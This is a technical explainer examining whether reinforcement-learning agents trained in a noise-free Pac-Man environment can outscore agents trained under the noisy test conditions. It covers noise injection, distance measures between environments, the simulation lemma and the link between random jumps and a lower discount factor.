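# Whether training in a cleaner environment than test time can beat matched training

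## What is compared when an agent trains in a cleaner environment than its test?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its choices to collect more reward later. Agents often learn in a simulator and then work in a place that rarely matches it perfectly. Engineers therefore usually make the simulator as much like the place of use as they can, including its disturbances. Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) questioned this habit in *The Indoor-Training Effect* with an example from tennis. A player preparing for a windy outdoor match must decide whether to practise in the wind or indoors, where she can get her strokes right first.

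Bono and colleagues compare two software agents that use the same learning algorithm and play the same number of training games. One trains in the original game, and the other trains in a version with noise added to the way one position leads to the next. Both are then scored in the noisy version. In several cases across 60 variants of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, the agent trained without noise scored higher, which Bono and colleagues call the indoor-training effect. They do not claim that noise itself helps, since both agents did worse when the noise was stronger.

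The comparison is between two agents that are tested in the same noisy environment. The matched agent also trains in this test environment, while the clean-trained agent trains in the clean environment, a version without the added noise. Bono and colleagues call the matched agent the Learnability agent and the clean-trained agent the Generalization agent. The names come from Bono's 2022 master's thesis. *On Structured Domain Generation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* defined learnability as the ability to learn a new environment from scratch, and generalization as the ability to adapt to an unseen one.

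### Pac-Man as a decision problem

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has five parts: the states the world can be in, the actions the agent can take, the transition function, the rewards and the discount factor. The transition function, $T(s' \mid s,a)$, gives the probability of each next state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, regardless of what happened earlier.

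In the Pac-Man of Bono and colleagues, each square of a small grid holds Pac-Man, a ghost, a food pellet, a wall or nothing, and one complete arrangement of the grid is a state. The actions are Left, Right, Up and Down, except into walls. Pac-Man always goes where the agent steers, but the ghosts move at random even in the clean game, so "clean" does not mean free of chance. Each time step costs 1 point, a pellet brings 20, death costs 200 and clearing the grid brings 500. (The appendix to an earlier version, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024), in *Look Around!*, has 10 for a pellet and 500 for death instead.)

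A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. Its value in a state is the total reward it can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1; Bono and colleagues set it to 0.9.

In a made-up position, one pellet remains, two squares to Pac-Man's right. A ghost stands beside the square in between, and if Pac-Man moves into that square, the ghost will step into it at the same time with probability 0.5. To keep the calculation short, the example ignores the ghost on every other move. Pac-Man can also reach the pellet by a detour of four moves.

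Going straight and surviving gives −1 on the first move and −1 + 20 + 500 = 519 on the second, for a discounted value of −1 + 0.9 × 519 = 466.1. Going straight and dying gives −201. The average of the two is about 133. The detour gives −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × 519, or about 376, so a good policy takes the detour. If the ghost instead enters the middle square with probability 0.1, going straight is worth about 399 and is the better move. The break-even probability is just under 14%. The grid, actions and rewards are the same in both cases, so the change in the transition function alone reverses the best move.

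### How the agents learn

The agent does not know the transition function. In the main experiments it keeps a table with one number, $Q(s,a)$, for each pair of state and action: its current estimate of the reward to come if it takes $a$ in $s$. After every move it corrects one entry, shifting it a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a fresh estimate $y$:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,y$$

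Bono and colleagues used two rules for computing $y$. The first is Q-learning:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)$$

The second is SARSA, whose name spells out the sequence it uses (state, action, reward, state, action):

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

In both, $r$ is the reward just received and $s'$ is the state just reached. The learning rate $\alpha$ was 0.05 in these experiments. The two differ in the last term. Q-learning uses the highest estimate among all actions $b$ available in the next state, whether or not the agent then takes that action. SARSA uses the estimate for $a'$, the action the agent actually takes. The program listings for the two in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) differ in little else.

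A single move can produce very different updates in Q-learning and SARSA. Suppose the current entry is 0 and the move's reward is −1. In the next state, the best action has an estimate of 100, but the agent explores and picks one with an estimate of −200. Q-learning's target is −1 + 0.9 × 100 = 89, which raises the entry to 4.45. SARSA's target is −1 + 0.9 × (−200) = −181, which lowers the entry to −9.05.

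Over the course of training, this can lead to different behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the example of a walker who must cross a grid along the edge of a cliff. Q-learning finds the shortest path, right at the edge, although the walker's random trial steps keep making it fall off during training. SARSA takes those falls into account when it values the squares near the edge, and settles on a safer path further in. So a SARSA agent can learn some caution from its own random steps, even in an environment with no noise.

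The trial steps are necessary, since an agent that always took the action with the highest current estimate might never find out that another was better. Bono and colleagues tried two rules for them. Under the ε-greedy rule the agent takes a random action with probability ε and the action with the highest estimate otherwise. Under Boltzmann exploration the probability of each action rises with its estimate:

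$$\Pr(a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the agent favours actions with higher estimated values; a high temperature makes the choice nearly even. Boltzmann exploration gives worse-looking actions lower probabilities, whereas ε-greedy ignores the estimates when it picks at random. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes Boltzmann probabilities as changing more smoothly with the estimates.

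Bono and colleagues set $\tau$ to 1.5. When the estimates for two actions differ by 3 points, the agent then picks the better-looking one about 88% of the time. When they differ by 30 points, it picks the worse-looking one about once in 500 million choices. Such differences arise easily in a game with rewards of 500 and penalties of 200, so a Boltzmann agent may almost stop exploring some states early on, while an ε-greedy agent with a fixed ε keeps exploring. The exploration rule therefore affects which parts of the game an agent ever sees, and so does noise in the game.

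### Two agents in one test, or one agent in two tests

Two training environments and two test environments give four combinations. The scores in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| | Test in the clean game | Test in the noisy game |
|---|---|---|
| Training in the clean game | 400 | 250 (clean-trained agent) |
| Training in the noisy game | 260 | 200 (matched agent) |

Researchers studying generalisation usually compare the scores within a row of such a table. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, a video about the paper of the same name, Madan and Bono (2025) describe the generalisation gap as the drop in an agent's performance when it trains and is tested in different environments. For the agent in the top row, the drop is 400 − 250 = 150 points, which looks like a failure.

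The indoor-training effect concerns the right-hand column, where the clean-trained agent scores 250 and the matched agent scores 200. Noise lowers the clean-trained agent's score from 400 to 250, but its score in the clean game is not part of this comparison. An agent can also have a small gap between training and test scores and still perform badly. One that has learned nothing and dies at once in either game has a gap close to zero. Bono made the same distinction in the thesis between this gap and absolute performance on the test. Someone choosing a training environment needs to compare absolute test performance.

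The bottom-left cell, which gives the noise-trained agent's score in the clean game, is not part of the claim but helps to interpret it. In the invented table, this agent is also far behind in the clean game, which would suggest that it learned to play less well. If it had scored 400 there, the explanation would have to be something about the noisy test itself.

*A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests a method for steering groups of agents with noise in their observations during training only, testing only, both, and neither. With noise only in training, the method still outperformed the baselines at completing the task, but it did worse on an additional goal than it had with noise in both phases or in neither. However, the noise had a scale of 0.05 in the training-only case and 0.02 in the testing-only case, so comparing those two cases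 can't separate the effect of when the noise was present from the effect of its strength.

Bono and colleagues (2025) use the word "target" for both environments. They write the clean environment as $\mathcal{M}_T$ and label it the "original Target Environment" because it is the game to which they add noise. The same figure caption also uses "target" for the noisy environment, $\mathcal{M}_\delta$, where the agent is tested. In most writing on transfer, the target is the environment where the agent has to perform, which here is always the noisy game. A reader who takes $\mathcal{M}_T$ for the test environment will therefore get the result backwards.

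### Where the noise enters

"Noisy" can mean several things, and they do not all pose the same problem to a learner.

Noise in the transitions changes what happens next. Madan and Bono give the example of two Pac-Man games that differ only in their transition function. In one, a ghost mostly goes left, and in the other it goes left or right with equal probability. The noise they add is more drastic, because it gives some probability to jumps that the rules of the game forbid, so a ghost or Pac-Man can land in a far corner after a single step. They draw new noise before every game, so the matched agent trains with noise generated in the same way as the test noise, but not with the same random numbers.

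Observation noise corrupts what the agent sees without changing the environment, as when a camera image has wrong pixels. The agent then no longer knows for certain which state it is in, so the best policy may need to remember earlier observations. Reward noise corrupts the score the agent receives. If the errors are independent and average to zero, every policy keeps its expected value, so the best policy stays the same but is harder to learn.

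Noise in the agent's own actions is a slip between choice and execution, such as a robot's wheel that skids. If the environment replaces the chosen action with a random one with probability $\eta$, this amounts to a new transition function:

$$T'(s' \mid s,a) = (1-\eta)\,T(s' \mid s,a) + \frac{\eta}{|A(s)|}\sum_{b \in A(s)} T(s' \mid s,b)$$

where $A(s)$ is the set of actions open to the agent in state $s$. Exploration looks similar from the outside, but it belongs to the agent's training and a programmer can switch it off for the test.

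The discussion below focuses mainly on transitions, which Bono chose in the thesis because they gave the experimenter more control. Much of the earlier work tested generalisation by altering game elements or adding noise to the pixels, and it was hard to tell how much such a change altered the agent's problem. Noise in the transition function directly enters the equations that define an action's value, and the experimenter can increase it gradually.

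### Why matching is the default

A good argument for training where one will test is that the best action depends on the transition function, as the ghost beside the corridor shows. An agent trained with the 10% ghost would go straight, and against the 50% ghost it would die half the time, while the matched agent would take the detour. Noise can also lead to states that never occur in the clean game, and a table has no useful entries for states the agent has never visited.

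Experience also supports this. Malik, Li and Ravikumar begin their theoretical study of how much experience an agent needs to cope with several environments by observing that agents often fail outside their training environment, even when the new situation seems similar. In *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao (2025) describes this kind of poor generalisation as the main obstacle to real-world use. In *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026), agents that trained with deliberate disturbances coped better with ambiguous instructions and imperfect tool feedback. They also did better on standard noise-free benchmarks, which is nearly the opposite of the indoor-training effect.

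Madan gave the rule of thumb in MIT News' *New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions*: in training, one should "capture the deployment condition's transition function as well as you can". This is hard to fault as advice about which policy to aim for. It is less useful for predicting which policy an agent will have reached when training stops, which in the main experiments of Bono and colleagues was after 1,000 games.

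## How is the distance between a training and a test environment measured?

The advice to match the training environment to the test environment is hard to follow without a way to measure how far apart the two are. Bono and colleagues create the noisy game from the clean one by a fixed procedure with one adjustable parameter, the standard deviation of the noise, which they treat as a "metric of distance" between the games. The label is convenient, but the noise level does not measure how often the noisy game departs from the clean one, or how much reward an agent might lose as a result.

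### Noise injection step by step

The method begins by listing every state the game can reach. From each state, the program tries every move open to Pac-Man and the ghosts, adds any new states to the list, and stops when it finds no more.

The program then computes the transition function. Pac-Man and the ghosts move independently, so the probability of a next state is the product of the probabilities of their moves. If Pac-Man steps right and a single ghost goes up or right with equal probability, two next states are possible, each with probability 0.5. With two such ghosts, there would be four, each with probability 0.25.

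Next comes the noise. For every possible next state, including all those with probability zero, the program draws a random number $\delta$ from a normal distribution with mean 0. The standard deviation is 0.1 in the low-noise games and 0.5 in the high-noise games. Finally, the program combines the two and rescales:

$$T_\delta(s_j \mid s_i,a) = \frac{|S|\,p_{ij} + \delta_{ij}}{|S| + \sum_k \delta_{ik}}$$

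Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability of going from state $s_i$ to state $s_j$ under action $a$ in the clean game, and $|S|$ is the number of states. The division makes the new probabilities sum to one.

The factor $|S|$ looks odd, and Bono explains it in the thesis. A move has only a few legal next states, but it has a random number for every state in the game. Without the factor, the legal moves would have a total weight of 1, and the random numbers would swamp it. In a game with 100 states and a standard deviation of 0.1, around 80% of the probability would go to normally impossible states (if negative numbers count as zero). With 1,000 states it would be almost 98%, and Pac-Man would hardly ever go where the agent steered. Multiplying by $|S|$ lets the weight of the legal moves grow along with the number of random ones, so that the same noise level means about the same thing on a small grid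 and a large one. (The thesis has the number of states raised to the number of agents instead. The two agree if "states" there means the squares that one agent can occupy.)

### A worked example with 100 states

Suppose the game has 100 states and a move has two legal next states, each with probability 0.5. Before the noise, the two legal entries in the numerator are 100 × 0.5 = 50 each, and the other 98 are zero. After the low noise, the legal entries are still close to 50 and the other 98 are scattered around zero, so about 49 are negative. An entry of −0.08 becomes a "probability" of about −0.0008.

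A program can't sensibly draw a next state with a negative probability, and neither the thesis nor the later paper explains what happens to these entries. The code published by Bono and colleagues should show this. Two obvious repairs are to set the negative entries to zero or to drop their minus signs.

If the program sets negative values to zero, each of the 98 entries averages $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.4 times the standard deviation $\sigma$. When $\sigma$ is 0.1, the entries add up to about 3.9, while the legal moves add up to 100, so the entries get 3.9/103.9 of the probability. If the program drops the minus signs instead, the sum of the entries doubles.

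| Treatment of negative entries | Probability moved to normally impossible states, noise 0.1 | Noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | about 4% | about 16% |
| Minus sign dropped | about 7% | about 28% |

Bono and colleagues don't report these percentages, which are calculated from the printed formula. If negative entries are set to zero, an impossible jump occurs about once in 27 moves in the low-noise game and about once in 6 in the high-noise game. So even "low" noise will disrupt most games that last more than a few dozen moves. Raising the standard deviation fivefold raises the share of jumps only about fourfold. The treatment of negative entries, which the paper doesn't explain, affects this share almost as much as doubling the noise.

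The mean of the noise also affects how much probability goes to impossible states. In the thesis, Bono tried ten levels between 0 and 1 for the standard deviation and ten for the mean. With a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0, about 28% of the probability goes to impossible states when negative entries are set to zero. With a standard deviation of 0 and a mean of 1, every state receives an extra 1, and about 49% goes to impossible states. A drawing in the published paper illustrates the method with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and shows a legal move keeping a probability of 0.95. The formula gives about 0.83, so the drawing is best read as a sketch. The main experiments all use a mean of 0.

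### A new draw for every game

Clean transition functions are mostly zeros, so they take little memory to store. With 100 states, four actions and two legal next states per move, only 800 numbers need to be stored. Noise fills in all 40,000 entries, and with 10,000 states there would be 400 million. For larger games, the thesis therefore describes a program that generates the noise only when needed. The program seeds its random number generator with the run's start time multiplied by a number that identifies the state, plus the number of the action. The same seed always produces the same noise, so if Pac-Man repeats an action in the same state during that run, the transition probabilities stay the same.

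The thesis does not make clear whether a "run" is one game or a whole course of training, so its matched agents may have practised on a single noisy game throughout. Such an agent could in principle learn where the jumps from a given square tend to lead. The later paper uses fresh noise for each game, so there are no such patterns to learn. Only the average stays the same from game to game, and in that average every impossible state is about equally likely.

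The redrawing also shows that a noise level is not quite a distance, because two games with the same noise level can be nearly as far from each other as from the clean game. By the same calculation as above, two independent draws at the low level differ from each other by about 3% of the probability, and each differs from the clean game by about 4%.

### Total variation, Kullback–Leibler and Wasserstein

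The "share of probability moved" in these examples has a standard name, total variation distance. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over next states it is

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{s} |P(s) - Q(s)|$$

The distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that share no next states. The sum is halved because it counts moved probability twice, once at the state that loses it and once at the state that gains it.

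Total variation does not depend on which outcomes the probability moves to. Bono and colleagues also tested games with no injected noise in which the ghost chose differently among its legal moves. Their "FollowingGhost" takes the step that brings it closest to Pac-Man with probability $p$, and otherwise picks another legal move at random. On a square with three legal moves and $p$ = 0.6, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 instead of one third each, a total variation of 0.27. By this measure the game is further from the clean one than the high-noise game is, although nothing in it would look strange to someone who knows Pac-Man. As a side effect, setting $p$ = 0.3 makes the ghost step away from Pac-Man 70% of the time when it has only two legal moves.

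The total variation in this case depends on the square. With $p$ = 0.6, it is 0.27 where the ghost has three moves and 0.1 where it has two. A single number for the whole environment can be the largest value over all states and actions, or an average over those that occur under a given policy. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses such an average, which ignores changes in places the agent never goes. For injected noise the choice makes little difference, since the same recipe applies to every state and action.

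A second measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares probabilities by their ratio:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_s P(s)\,\ln\frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}$$

The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. If $P$ allows a next state that $Q$ rules out, the ratio's denominator is zero and the divergence is infinite. The noisy game allows next states that the clean game rules out, so its divergence from the clean game is infinite at any noise level. The divergence of the clean game from the noisy one is finite, about 0.04 for the low noise and 0.18 for the high noise.

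Unlike total variation, the Wasserstein distance accounts for how far the probability moves. It is the smallest possible sum of probability moved times distance travelled when turning one distribution into the other. Moving 4% of the probability to states one square away gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.04, and moving it to states five squares away gives 0.20, while the total variation is 0.04 in both cases. This helps distinguish a drifting ghost from a teleporting one. But distance on the grid is a poor guide to lost reward, because a ghost that lands one square closer may kill Pac-Man, while one that lands five squares further away does no harm.

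### Planning for a whole set of environments

Engineers often don't know the test environment well enough to measure its distance from the simulator. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, start from this problem: the best policy can be very sensitive to transition probabilities, and estimates of those probabilities are often far from accurate. Robust planning replaces the single transition function with an uncertainty set, which contains every transition function within some distance of the estimate. It then looks for the policy whose worst result over the set is best:

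$$\max_\pi \; \min_{T \in \mathcal{U}} \; V^\pi_T$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is the uncertainty set and $V^\pi_T$ is the value of policy $\pi$ under transition function $T$.

Suppose the engineer estimates that the ghost beside the corridor enters the middle square with probability 0.10, but allows for an error of 0.05 either way. Going straight beats the detour by about 24 points at 0.10, but scores about 10 points less than the detour at 0.15, the worst case in the set. The robust policy therefore takes the detour, and if the estimate was right, it scores about 24 points less than going straight.

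The size of the set can come from data. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* describes a method that uses past observations to construct a region containing the true parameters with a chosen probability, then finds the policy with the best worst-case performance in that region. The shape of the set can come from a bound on Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in *Robust Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2003), which showed that the robust calculation has no higher worst-case computational complexity than the ordinary one.

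The choice of distance determines which environments are in the set. If an engineer limits the divergence of the true transition function from the clean one, in that order, the set includes no game with injected noise, however large the limit. A total variation limit of 0.05 would include the low-noise game, but also games in which all the moved probability goes to the most harmful state. Planning for those games means assuming worse noise than any in the Pac-Man experiments, where the jumps are random.

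### Distances that include the rewards

A bisimulation metric measures how far apart two states are by what an agent can earn from them. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, extend this idea to states in two different MDPs. For a state $s$ in the first and $s'$ in the second, the distance is

$$d(s,s') = \max_a \Big\{ |R_1(s,a) - R_2(s',a)| + \gamma\, W\big(T_1(\cdot \mid s,a),\, T_2(\cdot \mid s',a);\, d\big) \Big\}$$

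where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rewards, and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance. The definition is circular, because $W$ uses $d$ itself as the cost of moving probability between states. One solves it by repetition, beginning with all distances at zero. The first round compares only the immediate rewards. The second adds the discounted cost of moving probability between next states, at the prices from the first round, and so on until the numbers settle. Tao and colleagues prove that the best achievable values of two states never differ by more than this distance.

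*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a distance of this kind to compare whole MDPs. It measures the distance from each state in either MDP to the closest state in the other, and defines the distance between the MDPs as the largest of these.

These metrics are closer than a noise level to what a designer cares about, but they have drawbacks. Because they take the maximum over actions, they count a difference in full even when it arises only from an action no sensible agent would take. *MICo* (2021), which proposes an alternative, notes that such a metric takes a lot of computation and may not match how similar two states are under an arbitrary policy.

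Tao and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how much reward a policy loses after a transfer, compared with the best policy in the new environment. With a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is 20 times the largest distance between corresponding states, plus 19 times the reward the policy already loses in its training environment. So a small distance doesn't guarantee a good result if the policy performs poorly where it trained. They checked the limit on random MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions, and it held in every trial, while an earlier measure of similarity was sometimes below the true loss. Multipliers this large suggest that the limit may be far above the true loss.

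### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma is an older result that works directly with total variation. Take one fixed policy $\pi$ and run it in two environments that have the same states, actions and rewards but different transition functions $T$ and $\hat T$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest total variation distance between the two for any state and action, and let $\Delta$ be the gap between the highest and lowest reward for a single step. Then the values of the policy in the two environments, $V$ and $\hat V$, satisfy

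$$|V(s) - \hat V(s)| \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\Delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

for every state $s$. The proof is short. The reward for the current step is the same in both environments, so the difference comes entirely from the next state. For a policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$,

$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[T(s' \mid s,a) - \hat T(s' \mid s,a)\big]\, V(s') \;+\; \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[V(s') - \hat V(s')\big]$$

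The first sum is the effect of landing in different states. At most $\varepsilon$ of the probability has moved, and no two states differ in value by more than $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is the gap between earning the highest reward forever and earning the lowest. The first part is therefore at most $\gamma\varepsilon\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. The second sum is an average of the same kind of difference one step later. If $D$ is the largest difference in any state, this part is at most $\gamma D$. Together,

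$$D \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\Delta}{1-\gamma} + \gamma D$$

and solving for $D$ gives the lemma.

With a discount factor of 0.9 and the low noise of the worked example, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.038 and the bound is about $3.4\Delta$. No policy's value can change by more than $10\Delta$, so the bound rules out about two thirds of the possible range. With the high noise, the bound is over $14\Delta$, so it adds no information beyond the $10\Delta$ limit.

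Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the reason. The usual proof lets a fresh $\varepsilon$ of the probability go astray at each step, as if none had strayed before. After seven high-noise moves that would add up to 114% of the probability. Lobel and Parr instead track the part that has not yet strayed, which after $t$ steps is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^t$. After seven moves at least 29% is left. For equal rewards their bound is

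$$|V(s) - \hat V(s)| \le \Delta\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}\right)$$

This comes to about 2.5 times $\Delta$ for the low noise and 6 times $\Delta$ for the high noise.

No better bound is possible from $\varepsilon$ alone, because Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches it exactly. An agent sits in a state that pays 1 at every step, and in the altered environment it slips with probability $\varepsilon$ into a state that pays nothing and has no exit. Jumps do much less harm in Pac-Man, because the game continues from another square after most of them and the big reward for clearing the grid comes only once. In the corridor example, single-step rewards run from −201 to 519, so $\Delta$ is 720. The improved bound for the low noise is about 1,800 points, although the best and worst outcomes of that position are only 720 points apart. *Theoretical Foundations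 and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress has to come from how one trains the simulator, since a sharper analysis of the gap isn't available.

The bound is more useful when the noise is tiny, and it raises doubt about one of Bono's early results. In the thesis, Bono tried noise with a standard deviation of $10^{-11}$ and found that the gap to the noise-free score "remains quite big". By the formula, such noise moves about four trillionths of the probability, and the lemma limits its effect on a policy's discounted score to less than a millionth of a point. Probably no jump occurred in the whole experiment. If the program followed the formula, something other than the amount of noise must have caused the gap, perhaps a difference in how the code ran clean and noisy games. Bono and colleagues did not return to this result in the later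 paper, so it is hard to know whether the same cause affected the later scores.

The lemma also limits how much reward is lost in the test environment by following the policy that is optimal in the training environment. Lobel and Parr show that this loss is at most twice the bound for a fixed policy. Moving the best policy for the test environment to the training environment lowers its value by at most one bound. The training-optimal policy does at least as well there, and moving it to the test environment lowers its value by at most one more bound. For the low noise, the loss may therefore be anywhere from zero to 5 times $\Delta$, which is half of the conceivable range.

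### Equal distances, unequal consequences

The corridor example, where the best move changes at a ghost probability of about 0.136, shows how much the performance lost to mismatch can vary when the training and test environments are a given distance apart.

| Ghost's probability in training | In the test | Total variation | Best policy in training | Best policy in the test | Mismatch cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
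| 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.03 | straight | straight | 0 |
| 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 | straight | detour | about 10 points |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | straight | detour | about 243 points |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | detour | detour | 0 |

A change of 0.40 lowers the score by 243 points in one case and not at all in the other, and a change of 0.03 can lower it more than a change of 0.40. The loss depends on whether the change pushes a decision past its break-even point, and on how much is at stake in that decision. Injected noise may well push few decisions past that point, because it sends Pac-Man to random states about equally often whichever way the agent steers, and so works much like a lower discount factor.

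Even if we knew exactly how much performance an agent loses to the mismatch, we could not tell which agent would do better in the test game, because training may stop before either has reached an optimal policy. How far each agent is from optimal at that point depends on how quickly it learns in its training game and which states it visits there, and the distance to the test game measures neither. Total variation is also symmetric, so the distance is the same whether an agent trains in the clean game and is tested in the noisy one or the reverse, but there is no reason to expect the same loss in both cases.

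## Can a policy learned without noise be the better one in principle?

No agent can average a higher score in the noisy game than the best policy for that game, because the best policy is by definition the one with the highest average score there, wherever it was learned. A matched agent that learned perfectly would therefore score at least as high on average as any agent trained without noise, as long as training and test count rewards in the same way.

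Bono and colleagues redraw the noise before every game, so "best" here means best on average over the draws, for a player who doesn't know the draw in advance.

So a clean-trained agent can win only if the matched agent learned so badly that it falls further short of the best possible performance in the same test than the clean-trained agent does.

### What each agent loses

Let $V(\pi)$ be the expected score of a policy $\pi$ in the noisy test. Let $\pi^*_N$ and $\pi^*_C$ be the best policies for the noisy and clean games, and let $\hat\pi_N$ and $\hat\pi_C$ be the policies that the matched and clean-trained agents have learned when training stops.

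The matched agent falls short of the best possible score by its learning error, $V(\pi^*_N) - V(\hat\pi_N)$. The clean-trained agent's shortfall has two parts:

$$V(\pi^*_N) - V(\hat\pi_C) = \underbrace{V(\pi^*_N) - V(\pi^*_C)}_{\text{mismatch cost}} + \underbrace{V(\pi^*_C) - V(\hat\pi_C)}_{\text{effect of its own imperfect learning}}$$

The clean-trained agent wins exactly when the matched agent's learning error is larger than this sum.

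In the invented scores used earlier, the clean-trained agent got 250 in the noisy game and the matched agent got 200. Suppose the best possible score in the noisy game is 300, and the best policy for the clean game would score 280 in the noisy one. The matched agent then loses 100 points to imperfect learning. The clean-trained agent loses 20 points to mismatch and 30 to imperfect learning, a total of 50, so it scores 50 points higher than the matched agent.

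This accounting explains nothing by itself, but it limits the possible explanations. The loss from mismatch can't be negative, so mismatch never helps the clean-trained agent. The effect of imperfect learning can be negative, and so help the agent, because behavior that is a mistake in the clean game sometimes works well under noise. If the clean game has several equally good policies, the loss from mismatch also depends on which one the agent learns, since they may score differently in the noisy game.

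Bono and colleagues come close to separating the loss due to mismatch from the loss due to imperfect learning. In an appendix, they divide the matched agent's regret by the clean-trained agent's. Regret is the shortfall from the best possible play, so a ratio above 1 means that the clean-trained agent did better. The ratio doesn't separate the two losses, though, and they state in the attached checklist that the paper makes no theoretical contribution.

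### Noise that works like a lower discount factor

Some kinds of noise make the game harder without changing how one should play it. Suppose that on every move, with probability $\varepsilon$, the game ignores the agent's action and puts it in a random state. The distribution of that state, $\mu$, is the same wherever the agent was and whatever it tried to do:

$$T_\varepsilon(s' \mid s,a) = (1-\varepsilon)\,T(s' \mid s,a) + \varepsilon\,\mu(s')$$

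Let $Q(s,a)$ now stand for the true value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and playing perfectly afterwards, and $V^*(s')$ for the value of the best action in $s'$. In the noisy game,

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma(1-\varepsilon)\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V^*(s') + \gamma\varepsilon\sum_{s'} \mu(s')\,V^*(s')$$

The last term contains neither $s$ nor $a$, so it is a constant, $c$. The equation describes the clean game with discount factor $\gamma(1-\varepsilon)$ instead of $\gamma$, and with $c$ added to every reward. In a game that never ends, this addition raises the value of every action by $c/(1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon))$ and does not change which action is best. The noisy game with discount factor $\gamma$ therefore has the same optimal policy as the clean game with discount factor $\gamma(1-\varepsilon)$.

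*The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2023) proves this for any distribution $\mu$. *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez, 2021) covers the special case in which all states are equally likely. This is close to the average effect of the noise that Bono and colleagues inject.

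With negative entries set to zero, the low noise causes a jump on 4% of moves and the high noise on 16%, as calculated earlier. For a discount factor of 0.9, these jumps give effective discount factors of 0.9 × 0.96 = 0.864 and 0.9 × 0.84 = 0.756. A reward ten moves away therefore counts for 35% of its value in the clean game, 23% under the low noise and 6% under the high noise. It makes sense that jumps shorten the agent's view. *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) explains that a discount factor can be read as a chance that everything stops after each step. A jump to a random state has a similar effect, because the agent loses whatever it was working towards.

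The clean-trained agent learned with a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.864, so the mismatch cost may not be zero. It is zero if the lower discount factor would change none of the agent's choices. Suppose the agent must choose between 20 points now and 30 points two moves later. The later reward is worth 24.3 points at a discount factor of 0.9 and 22.4 at 0.864, so the agent should wait in both cases. At 0.756 it is worth 17.1, so the agent should take the 20 points. A designer who knew how often jumps occur could remove the mismatch cost by training in the clean game with the lower discount factor.

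The effect of changing the discount factor varies by task. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, look for features of a task that limit the loss from planning with too short a horizon. Some of these features depend only on the rewards and others only on the transitions.

With little data, a shorter horizon can even be an advantage. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, generated 1,000 random MDPs with ten states and two actions, estimated a model of each from a few short runs, and computed the best policy for the estimated model. They then scored that policy in the true MDP with the true discount factor of 0.99. Planning with a lower discount factor often gave a better policy than planning with 0.99, and the best discount factor for planning rose towards 0.99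 as the data increased. A lower discount factor introduces some error, but it also leaves fewer policies to choose from, so the planner is less likely to pick one that looks good only because of errors in the model.

This supports the general idea that a planner can do better by solving a slightly wrong problem, but it does not support clean training in particular. By the equivalence above, a lower discount factor gives the same plan as adding random jumps to the model, so the planner whose model included noise did better in a test without it. The accounting allows either cleaner or noisier training to win. However, jumps in the model use up none of the planner's data, whereas real jumps take up some of a matched agent's moves.

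Random jumps are not the only harmless noise. A proof in the same paper by Jiang and colleagues covers an agent that sometimes stays where it is, like a robot whose wheels fail to turn. If this happens with probability $\alpha$, and rewards depend only on the state and the chosen action, the value of every policy is a fixed multiple of its value in the clean game with discount factor

$$\frac{\gamma(1-\alpha)}{1-\gamma\alpha}$$

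For $\gamma$ = 0.9, this is 0.883 when 16% of moves fail and 0.756 when the agent jumps on 16% of moves. Failures reduce it less because the agent is only delayed when it stands still, whereas it loses the progress it has made when it jumps.

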